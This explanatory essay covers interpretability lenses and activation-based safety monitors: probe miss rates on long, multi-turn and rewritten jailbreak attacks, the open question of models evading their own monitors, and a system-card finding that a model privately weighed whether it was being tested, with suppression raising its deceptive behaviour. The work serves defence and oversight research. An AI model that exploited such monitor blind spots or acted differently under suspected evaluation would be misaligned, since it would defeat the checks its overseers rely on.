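Effects that change sign disappear altogether. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give an example in which a direction has a strong effect in every context, but with opposite signs in each half of them. Its average slope is zero, so the lens can't detect it. In general, they show, the averaged matrix responds to a direction with a strength equal to

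average size of the response × agreement across later tokens × agreement across contexts,

where each agreement lies between 0 and 1. The half-open gate has an average response of 0.5 and an agreement of 1, because its slopes never point in opposite directions. The lens therefore can't distinguish it from a weaker signal that always gets through.

A test of the formula used a small transformer that had to track three hidden variables. The input sometimes showed the opposite of a variable's true value, and the preceding token indicated when it did. One variable was never reversed, another was reversed an eighth of the time, and the third was reversed half the time. The lens ranked the variables in that order, as predicted. For an ideal predictor, the third variable would have vanished from the lens, but here it did not. Its effects agreed across contexts much better than the theory implied,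 perhaps because the transformer had learned to correct the reversal so that later layers could treat both cases the same way.

The average still suits the lens's purpose, which is to show what an activation generally disposes the model to say. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that a lens vector is exactly the direction in which a tiny step has the largest average effect on a word across contexts.

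*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) compares the average Jacobian with the exact Jacobian for each prompt, using six kinds of prompt from the original paper, each with a known hidden concept. The table gives the result for the average Jacobian first, then for the exact one. The last column measures how far the readout is from the model's real output.

| Model | Concept ranked first | Concept in top ten | KL divergence from output |
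|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 19.5% → 29.5% | 40.7% → 41.4% | 10.4 → 6.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.4% → 28.6% | 50.7% → 39.3% | 7.3 → 4.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 30.5% → 23.8% | 60.4% → 48.3% | 4.7 → 3.3 |

The exact slopes match each model's output much better, but in two of the three models the hidden concept appears in the top ten less often with them. This supports averaging, though the effect depends on the task. For intermediate results in arithmetic, the exact slope improved the typical rank from 35 to 1 in Qwen and from 7 to 1 in OLMo. For prompts in other languages, it worsened the rank from 6 to 53 in Qwen and from 9 to 89 in OLMo. A researcher studying arithmetic with the averaged lens could easily miss a step the model had computed.

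*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a compromise, the J++-lens. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with weights that can be negative. Weights of opposite sign can keep slopes of +1 and −1 from cancelling. Clustering separates an open gate from a closed one only if their activations differ at the layer being clustered, and they may not differ there if the gate depends on a different token.

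Mackey and colleagues also prove that a model's readouts can in principle change while its outputs stay the same, because slopes depend partly on how the network would respond to activations it never produces.

### Are the early layers empty?

The R-lens tests whether the noise in early layers comes from the model or from the lens. It uses the same prompts and averaging as the Jacobian lens but applies relevance patching's rules in the backward pass. These rules hold normalization sizes and MLP gating factors constant and halve the gradient at products. Attention keeps its ordinary gradient. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models.

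Early layers seem to hold content that can be put into words, because the R-lens finds sensible words there using a different backward pass. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first shows it in layer 14. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appears in layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. In some cases, the concept appears only in early layers and the Jacobian lens never shows it. At "Verona", for instance, the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th.

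The developers measured how often the hidden concept reached the top ten, averaged over layers, for five kinds of prompt: two-step facts, other languages, associations, misspellings and rhymes. They tested ordinary transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many MLP blocks. The R-lens gave no advantage in the smallest model of each type, but it did better in all the others. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

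They also tested 30 two-step questions by removing each lens's direction for the hidden concept from the activations at the second-to-last prompt token, sampling eight answers before and after. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, and only when they removed the directions from just the first half of the layers. The set of questions is small, and removing a direction can have an inflated effect even if it isn't the one the model uses. Still, the larger effects make it unlikely that the clearer readouts are only a side effect of the new rules.

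A second result suggests that distance from the output is a problem for the lens. Looped transformers pass activations through the same layers several times, which makes the path to the output very long. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied Anthropic's recipe to two such models and got no usable readouts. The same fitting procedure with a nearer target produced usable readouts, and interventions along the new directions changed the models' answers as predicted.

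At least some of the early noise therefore comes from the lens, but the boundary that Gurnee and colleagues drew about a third of the way through the model may still mark a real change. In a test that didn't use the lens, they took sentences that mention a country, replaced the country's initial vector with a blend of two countries' vectors, and varied the proportions. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the activation shifted smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. "Japan" could be readable at "sushi" from the start as a close association of the word, and become available for general reasoning only later.

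### What a modified gradient measures

The R-lens coefficients are not slopes, even for tiny changes, but they read activations better because both lenses multiply their matrix by the whole of h. A slope predicts only the effect of a small change in h.

Normalization maps the vector (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13), and scaling the vector up or down doesn't change that output. The true Jacobian at (3, 4), multiplied by (3, 4), is therefore exactly zero. This is correct as a statement about small changes but useless as a description of what the vector contributes. Treating the vector's size as a constant when computing the Jacobian makes the product (0.85, 1.13), which is the actual output.

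Averaging over contexts only partly reduces the error. If the other context in the average has the vector (4, −3), at right angles to the first, its Jacobian passes (3, 4) at full strength. The average of the two gives (0.42, 0.57), half of the right answer. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries h past each normalization unchanged, so the signal doesn't vanish, but the estimated contribution of every layer that reads a normalized copy can be too small. These errors can build up over many layers, which fits the finding that the R-lens helps most in early ones. The R-lens changes the treatment of both normalization and MLP gates, and the published comparison doesn't show which change matters more.

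The R-lens thus measures how much of the output would be credited to the activation if the sizes and gating factors stayed fixed. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, altered the gradient for a similar purpose, to reproduce one output exactly. This credit can mispredict the effect of a change of any size, and confidence neurons would get none for their effect on normalization. The R-lens also averages over contexts, so it treats a gate that is open in half of them as half open. Its directions therefore need support from finite interventions even more than those of the Jacobian lens, which at least have a guaranteed meaning for small steps.

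### The review and the replications

At Anthropic's request, an outside researcher published a review of the paper. The reviewer found the swaps convincing evidence that models store intermediate results, but considered the lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer's main reservations were that many concepts have no single token and that crude averaging would produce false positives. Only the second concerns linearization. The reviewer saw the tiny step behind a Jacobian as an advantage because it is too small to make later layers start new computations, whose results would appear in the readout.

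The reviewer's team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted to 25 prompts, and found broadly similar behavior. But on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the evidence for separate steps in that model. Another replication, on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reproduced five of six headline findings, most clearly in the largest model.

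In a test on GPT-2 with 60 new prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the other lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead. Fitting it to 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the average improved its typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, so a few unusual positions had distorted the average, but it still did worse than the other lens. A version that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries seemed to do better at seven layers, but it was predicting little except commas and other filler.

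The next-token result is consistent with the original paper, where the Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. The result for later tokens is a more serious problem, since the lens averages over later positions. But neither measure tested for hidden intermediate concepts, and the logit lens is known to work well on GPT-2. The test also doesn't show that nonlinearity caused these results.

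Mackey and colleagues provide a closer comparison, with 371 of the original paper's own test prompts:

| Model | Median rank of the concept, logit lens | Median rank, Jacobian lens | In top ten, logit lens | In top ten, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 39 | 24 | 36.7% | 40.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 10 | 14 | 50.4% | 47.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 6 | 5 | 55.0% | 59.6% |

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens performed best on all six kinds of prompt. In these smaller models, its overall advantage is slight or absent, and the better lens depends on the task. For misspelled words in OLMo, the intended word had a median rank of 3 under the Jacobian lens and 31 under the logit lens. For arithmetic in the same model, the intermediate result typically ranked first under the logit lens and 11th under the Jacobian lens.

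## What this means for monitoring and steering tools

Google and Anthropic have built activation probes into the systems that screen conversations with their models. Auditors examine activations for information a model represents but doesn't write, and researchers have proposed keeping activations within a normal range along a trait direction. These tools depend on the linear account to different degrees. A monitor only has to predict behavior, so it can rely on a feature the model never uses, as long as that feature keeps occurring with the behavior. A steering tool has to change something that affects the output. An audit that explains why a model acted has to identify what the model used on that occasion.

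### Probes that screen conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activation in a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash by a set of weights, averages the results over the prompt, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. After training on short prompts, it missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks placed in prompts with very large amounts of code.

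Much of this apparent failure of linear readouts comes from the averaging. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. Suppose also that an attention probe, which gives each token a learned weight before averaging, gives each attack token about 400 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| How the probe combines the scores | 200-token prompt | 900,000-token prompt |
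|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | 5.0 | −0.7 |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The last method, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced for probes, doesn't dilute the attack. Kramár and colleagues tried something similar with their linear probe, training it as before but taking the highest value of a running average at test time. The probe then missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but raised many more false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to produce a high score.

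The nonlinear probe selected for further tests passes each activation through a small MLP, computes attention-weighted averages within 10-token windows, and takes the highest average. The table shows the percentage of attacks each method missed and the percentage of harmless prompts it flagged. In the multi-turn attacks, the harmful intent emerges over several messages.

| Method | Missed: short | Missed: long | Missed: multi-turn | Missed: known jailbreaks | Flagged: long, harmless | Flagged: multi-turn, harmless |
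|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

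Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. No method did best on every kind of input. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised by rewriting them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

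*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept Anthropic's probe linear. The probe checks whether the model is helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it reads every layer of the model as the answer is written. Averaging the probe's scores over 16 neighboring tokens during training improved it, as did giving the most weight in training to the tokens it rated most harmful. The weighting matters because each label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly.

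The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of recorded jailbreak attempts when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. This nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

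In the full system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the outcome depends on a weighted sum of the two scores. During a month of tests on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used about a fortieth of the computation a single large classifier would need to check everything. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts to jailbreak it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

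These results don't show that a linear probe would have solved Google's problem. The two companies monitored different kinds of misuse, and Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when comparing the probe with other classifiers. As *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out, both systems target misuse by people, so neither tests whether training could lead a model to evade its own monitor.

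### When good predictions come from the wrong feature

Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Part of its score may therefore come from scientific subject matter, which is common in requests about weapons but doesn't make a request harmful. A monitor can still work well with such a feature if most traffic isn't about science and a second classifier checks the requests the monitor flags. But the feature wouldn't explain well why the model treated a request as dangerous, and it would be a poor target for steering.

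*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directions that detect a behavior also control it. The first test used Gemma 2-2B-it, which puts code-block markers around its JSON output. The direction that favors an opening brace over a marker separated the two formats. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every reply, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. Every reply had markers below a steering strength of 2.5 and none did above 3.5, so a test with only weak steering would have missed the effect.

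The same model often invents answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. But adding the direction given by the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less often and invent answers more often. The words this direction favored suggested it reflected differences in the form of the prompts.

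Galeone and colleagues also asked whether the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one could predict such failures. For invented answers, the angle was about 83°. But for the formatting habit, a direction computed from activations was also nearly at right angles to the direction that controlled the habit, so measuring the angle can't replace an intervention.

In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them in any architecture or model size tested. The paper recommends that developers pair detection with another response, such as declining to answer or looking up the facts. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a probe to predict how errors in a model's written reasoning would affect its answers. Across 11,556 generated texts, steering along the probe's direction did no better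 than steering along random ones. Steering strongly along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases in one group, so using only one direction was part of the problem.

A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether its direction will control behavior. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined models that change their answers when a user pushes back. Removing the directions found by probes that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although both probes were significantly better than chance. Removing the direction found by a probe that scored 0.778 reduced the changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models aren't enough to establish a threshold, and *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* provides a counterexample. Its probes for eagerness to use tools and for risk calibration had almost equal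 R² (0.792 and 0.795), but only the first found a direction that could increase its trait.

The same probe can also work for both detection and control. In *Legible Failures* (2026), models had to keep track of which fact belonged to which person or thing in a text. When a probe's answer disagreed with the model's, the researchers pushed the activation toward the probe's answer, which raised accuracy in all eight models. The probe also predicted errors better than the models' own confidence did when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed. It was probably reading information that later layers could use but sometimes didn't.

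The evidence supports distinguishing between prediction and mechanism. A steering tool, however, needs only a direction with the right effects, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, as Braun's differently built vectors showed. An audit also needs evidence about the model's normal computation.

Monitors are also less reliable than a high test score suggests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) scored probes by how often they ranked a positive example above a negative one, so guessing scores 50. A standard probe trained on one set of math problems scored only 63.0 on another, even with the same model. Describing activations by their relation to a fixed set of examples raised the score to 75.3. However, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), probes of a fixed prompt tolerate changes in numerical precision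 and in how many prompts the computer processes at once.

### Internal readouts in safety audits

Anthropic analyzed Claude Mythos Preview's internals and reported in the model's system card that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested (jc-aiwiki, *Claude Mythos Preview*). This readout alone doesn't show that the thought affected the model's behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the representations involved, deceptive behavior increased by more than it had in recent earlier models. That finite intervention is stronger evidence that awareness of being tested affects the model's behavior, although it doesn't explain any particular transcript.

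The Jacobian lens can help auditors form such hypotheses. Watching for a fixed list of words takes little compute, because each word needs only one dot product per layer, between its lens vector and the activation. In a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers in its residual stream and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, producing a token takes roughly 129 billion operations. Watching 1,000 words in five layers adds about 82 million, or 0.06%, while scoring the whole vocabulary in every layer would take about 180 billion. The monitor should use the raw scores, because a softmax over the watched words alone would force their probabilities to add up to 1, and some word would look likely even in a harmless conversation.

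An auditor who finds "fake" or "test" in a readout can rerun the model on the same transcript with that direction removed or swapped to see whether the model's behavior changes. A concept's absence from the readout is only weak evidence that the model isn't using it, because the lens can miss concepts the model uses.

### Capping a trait direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, propose steering a model only when it departs from its usual character. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activation during full role-play from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction, v, is the Assistant Axis. Activation capping replaces an activation h with

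h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v has length 1 and τ is the lowest value allowed along the axis. If τ is 10, capping raises a value of 4 to 10 and leaves a value of 14 unchanged. An ordinary steering vector of strength 6 would raise them to 10 and 20. Capping therefore acts as a gate, which spares most ordinary answers.

Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of values from about 900,000 role-play and ordinary responses. Harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of ability did not drop. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and τ, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. If 80% of prompts had produced harmful responses before capping, about 32% still would.

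The intervention shows that the axis affects behavior, but not that it measures harmfulness. A model's position on the axis in one turn correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers in the next. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues think a single linear direction is probably too simple to describe the assistant persona, and they regard using capping in products as an open problem.

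A cap also needs testing outside the conditions in which researchers set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values of τ chosen for English don't transfer to other languages. Suppose τ is 10 but the model's normal value in another language is 7. Capping would then alter even ordinary answers in that language. A developer would need to set τ separately for each language and check that the direction still has the same effect in each one.

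### Linear and nonlinear monitors

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with terms for combinations of activations. If z is the average activation over a prompt, their truncated polynomial classifier computes

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The others can represent products, such as the one between a disc's owner and the player's turn that defeated linear probes for color in Othello. Oldfield and colleagues train the terms in order, so the monitor can stop after the linear term when the answer is clear and compute more when it isn't. In their tests, this often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters than the linear probe on average.

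The table compares monitors for harmful prompts by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a monitor misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones.

| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. On Gemma, the linear probe scored 97.83 on held-out examples from its training collection but almost 10 points lower on the test set, where the polynomial improved on it by less than one point.

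The advantage was larger on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with different rules for what counts as harmful. The polynomial raised F1 from 46.3 to 57.7 on Gemma. It caught 82% of toxic prompts instead of 79%, while flagging 8.0% of harmless ones instead of 12.5%. A stricter threshold alone can't improve both figures, so the extra terms probably captured useful information.

Polynomial probes also have drawbacks. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the full polynomial has about a million parameters, roughly 250 times as many as the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues have not tested it with little training data and expect it would then need stronger measures against overfitting. Its score can be divided exactly among combinations of neurons, but this explains little. For a request to make a nuclear bomb, the score was 18.11, and the most influential pairs of neurons each contributed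 about 0.005. A linear probe's score is easier to break down because it is a sum of one contribution per neuron. High-order terms can also make the polynomial's score unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, since doubling an activation multiplies a fifth-order term by 32.

Nonlinear probes often add little, which is a strong case for staying linear. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), an MLP probe for the truth of medical answers raised the ranking score by only 0.037 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference was within the margin of error in 15 of 16 conditions. The simplest method, which uses the difference between two averages, did best on the writing style least like the training data. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also found that such simple probes transferred best from one model to another. *Why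 Linear Interpretability Works* cites evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat linear ones.

A linear probe's success is also easier to interpret than a very flexible probe's. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that a very flexible probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. This matters less for monitoring than for explanation, but a monitor that computes the property itself may be harder to check when the inputs change.

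Before switching to a nonlinear probe, developers should try reading more layers, changing how the linear probe combines tokens, and adding more varied training data. These changes explain much of the difference between the linear probes that failed and those that worked. If a nonlinear probe still does clearly better on inputs unlike its training data, it is probably worth the extra compute, since even an MLP is tiny compared with a language model. For steering, a linear direction is still the natural starting point, because a nonlinear probe doesn't provide a single direction that suits every prompt.

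### Checks before deployment

The first two checks below suit monitors, and the others matter most for steering and audits.

| Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, on prompts whose words don't give away the label | A probe that merely detects vocabulary |
| Measure false alarms at the threshold in use after every change to the model | Scores that have all shifted up or down |
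| Add and subtract the direction at several strengths, and do the same with random directions of equal length | Saturation, reversals, and effects that any disturbance would cause |
| Rerun the model with normalization and attention free to change, then hold each fixed | Effects that pass through a gate or a change of scale |
| Repeat the tests in other languages, with conflicting instructions and in very long prompts | Results that hold only while a gate stays open or closed |

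*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) proposes the comparison with a text-only classifier. The second check comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), where it detected most of the damaging model updates. Checking only whether the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones missed most of them. For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 0.1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags 1.8% of harmless prompts.

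Tiwari and colleagues found that deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading, so a monitor can also fail while the behavior continues. The third check extends the two-sign test used on injected vectors. When there are too many components to test them all, the reliability score for attribution patching can help decide which to test first.

### One probe worked through

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe on ordinary questions to predict when a model will say "I'm not sure". The probe measures uncertainty, x, which an attention head carries to the output. The score for "I'm not sure" relative to giving an answer is

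S = −2 + x·A,

where A is the head's attention to the token that holds x. In ordinary prompts A is 0.982. If the prompt demands an answer, the head attends to that instruction instead and A is 0.018.

In ordinary prompts, the model expresses doubt whenever x exceeds 2.04, so a probe with that threshold predicts this perfectly. In prompts that demand an answer, x would have to exceed 111 for the model to express doubt. The probe still measures uncertainty correctly in these prompts, but it wrongly predicts that the model will express it.

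The developer now tries the probe's direction as a steering vector, starting from x = 1. Unknown to the developer, the direction overlaps with the signal that controls attention. Steering at strength a therefore raises both x and the attention score by a. The table gives S, and the model's output expresses doubt when S is positive.

| Strength | Ordinary prompt | Prompt demanding an answer | Same prompt, attention held fixed |
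|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −2.60 | −2.00 | −2.09 |
| −3 | −3.46 | −2.00 | −2.04 |
| 0 | −1.02 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| +3 | 2.00 | −0.92 | −1.93 |
| +6 | 5.00 | 4.17 | −1.87 |

The direction does more than control expressed doubt, though a single test at +3 on an ordinary prompt would not show this. A strength of −6 lowers the score less than −3 does. When the prompt demands an answer, +6 makes the model express doubt, but only if attention can change. The vector therefore overrides the user's instruction as well as increasing uncertainty.

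The developer could remove the part of the direction that affects attention and repeat the test. At +3, the corrected vector gives a score of 1.93 on the ordinary prompt and −1.93 on the prompt that demands an answer. The model then expresses more doubt in ordinary conversation and still follows the instruction to answer.
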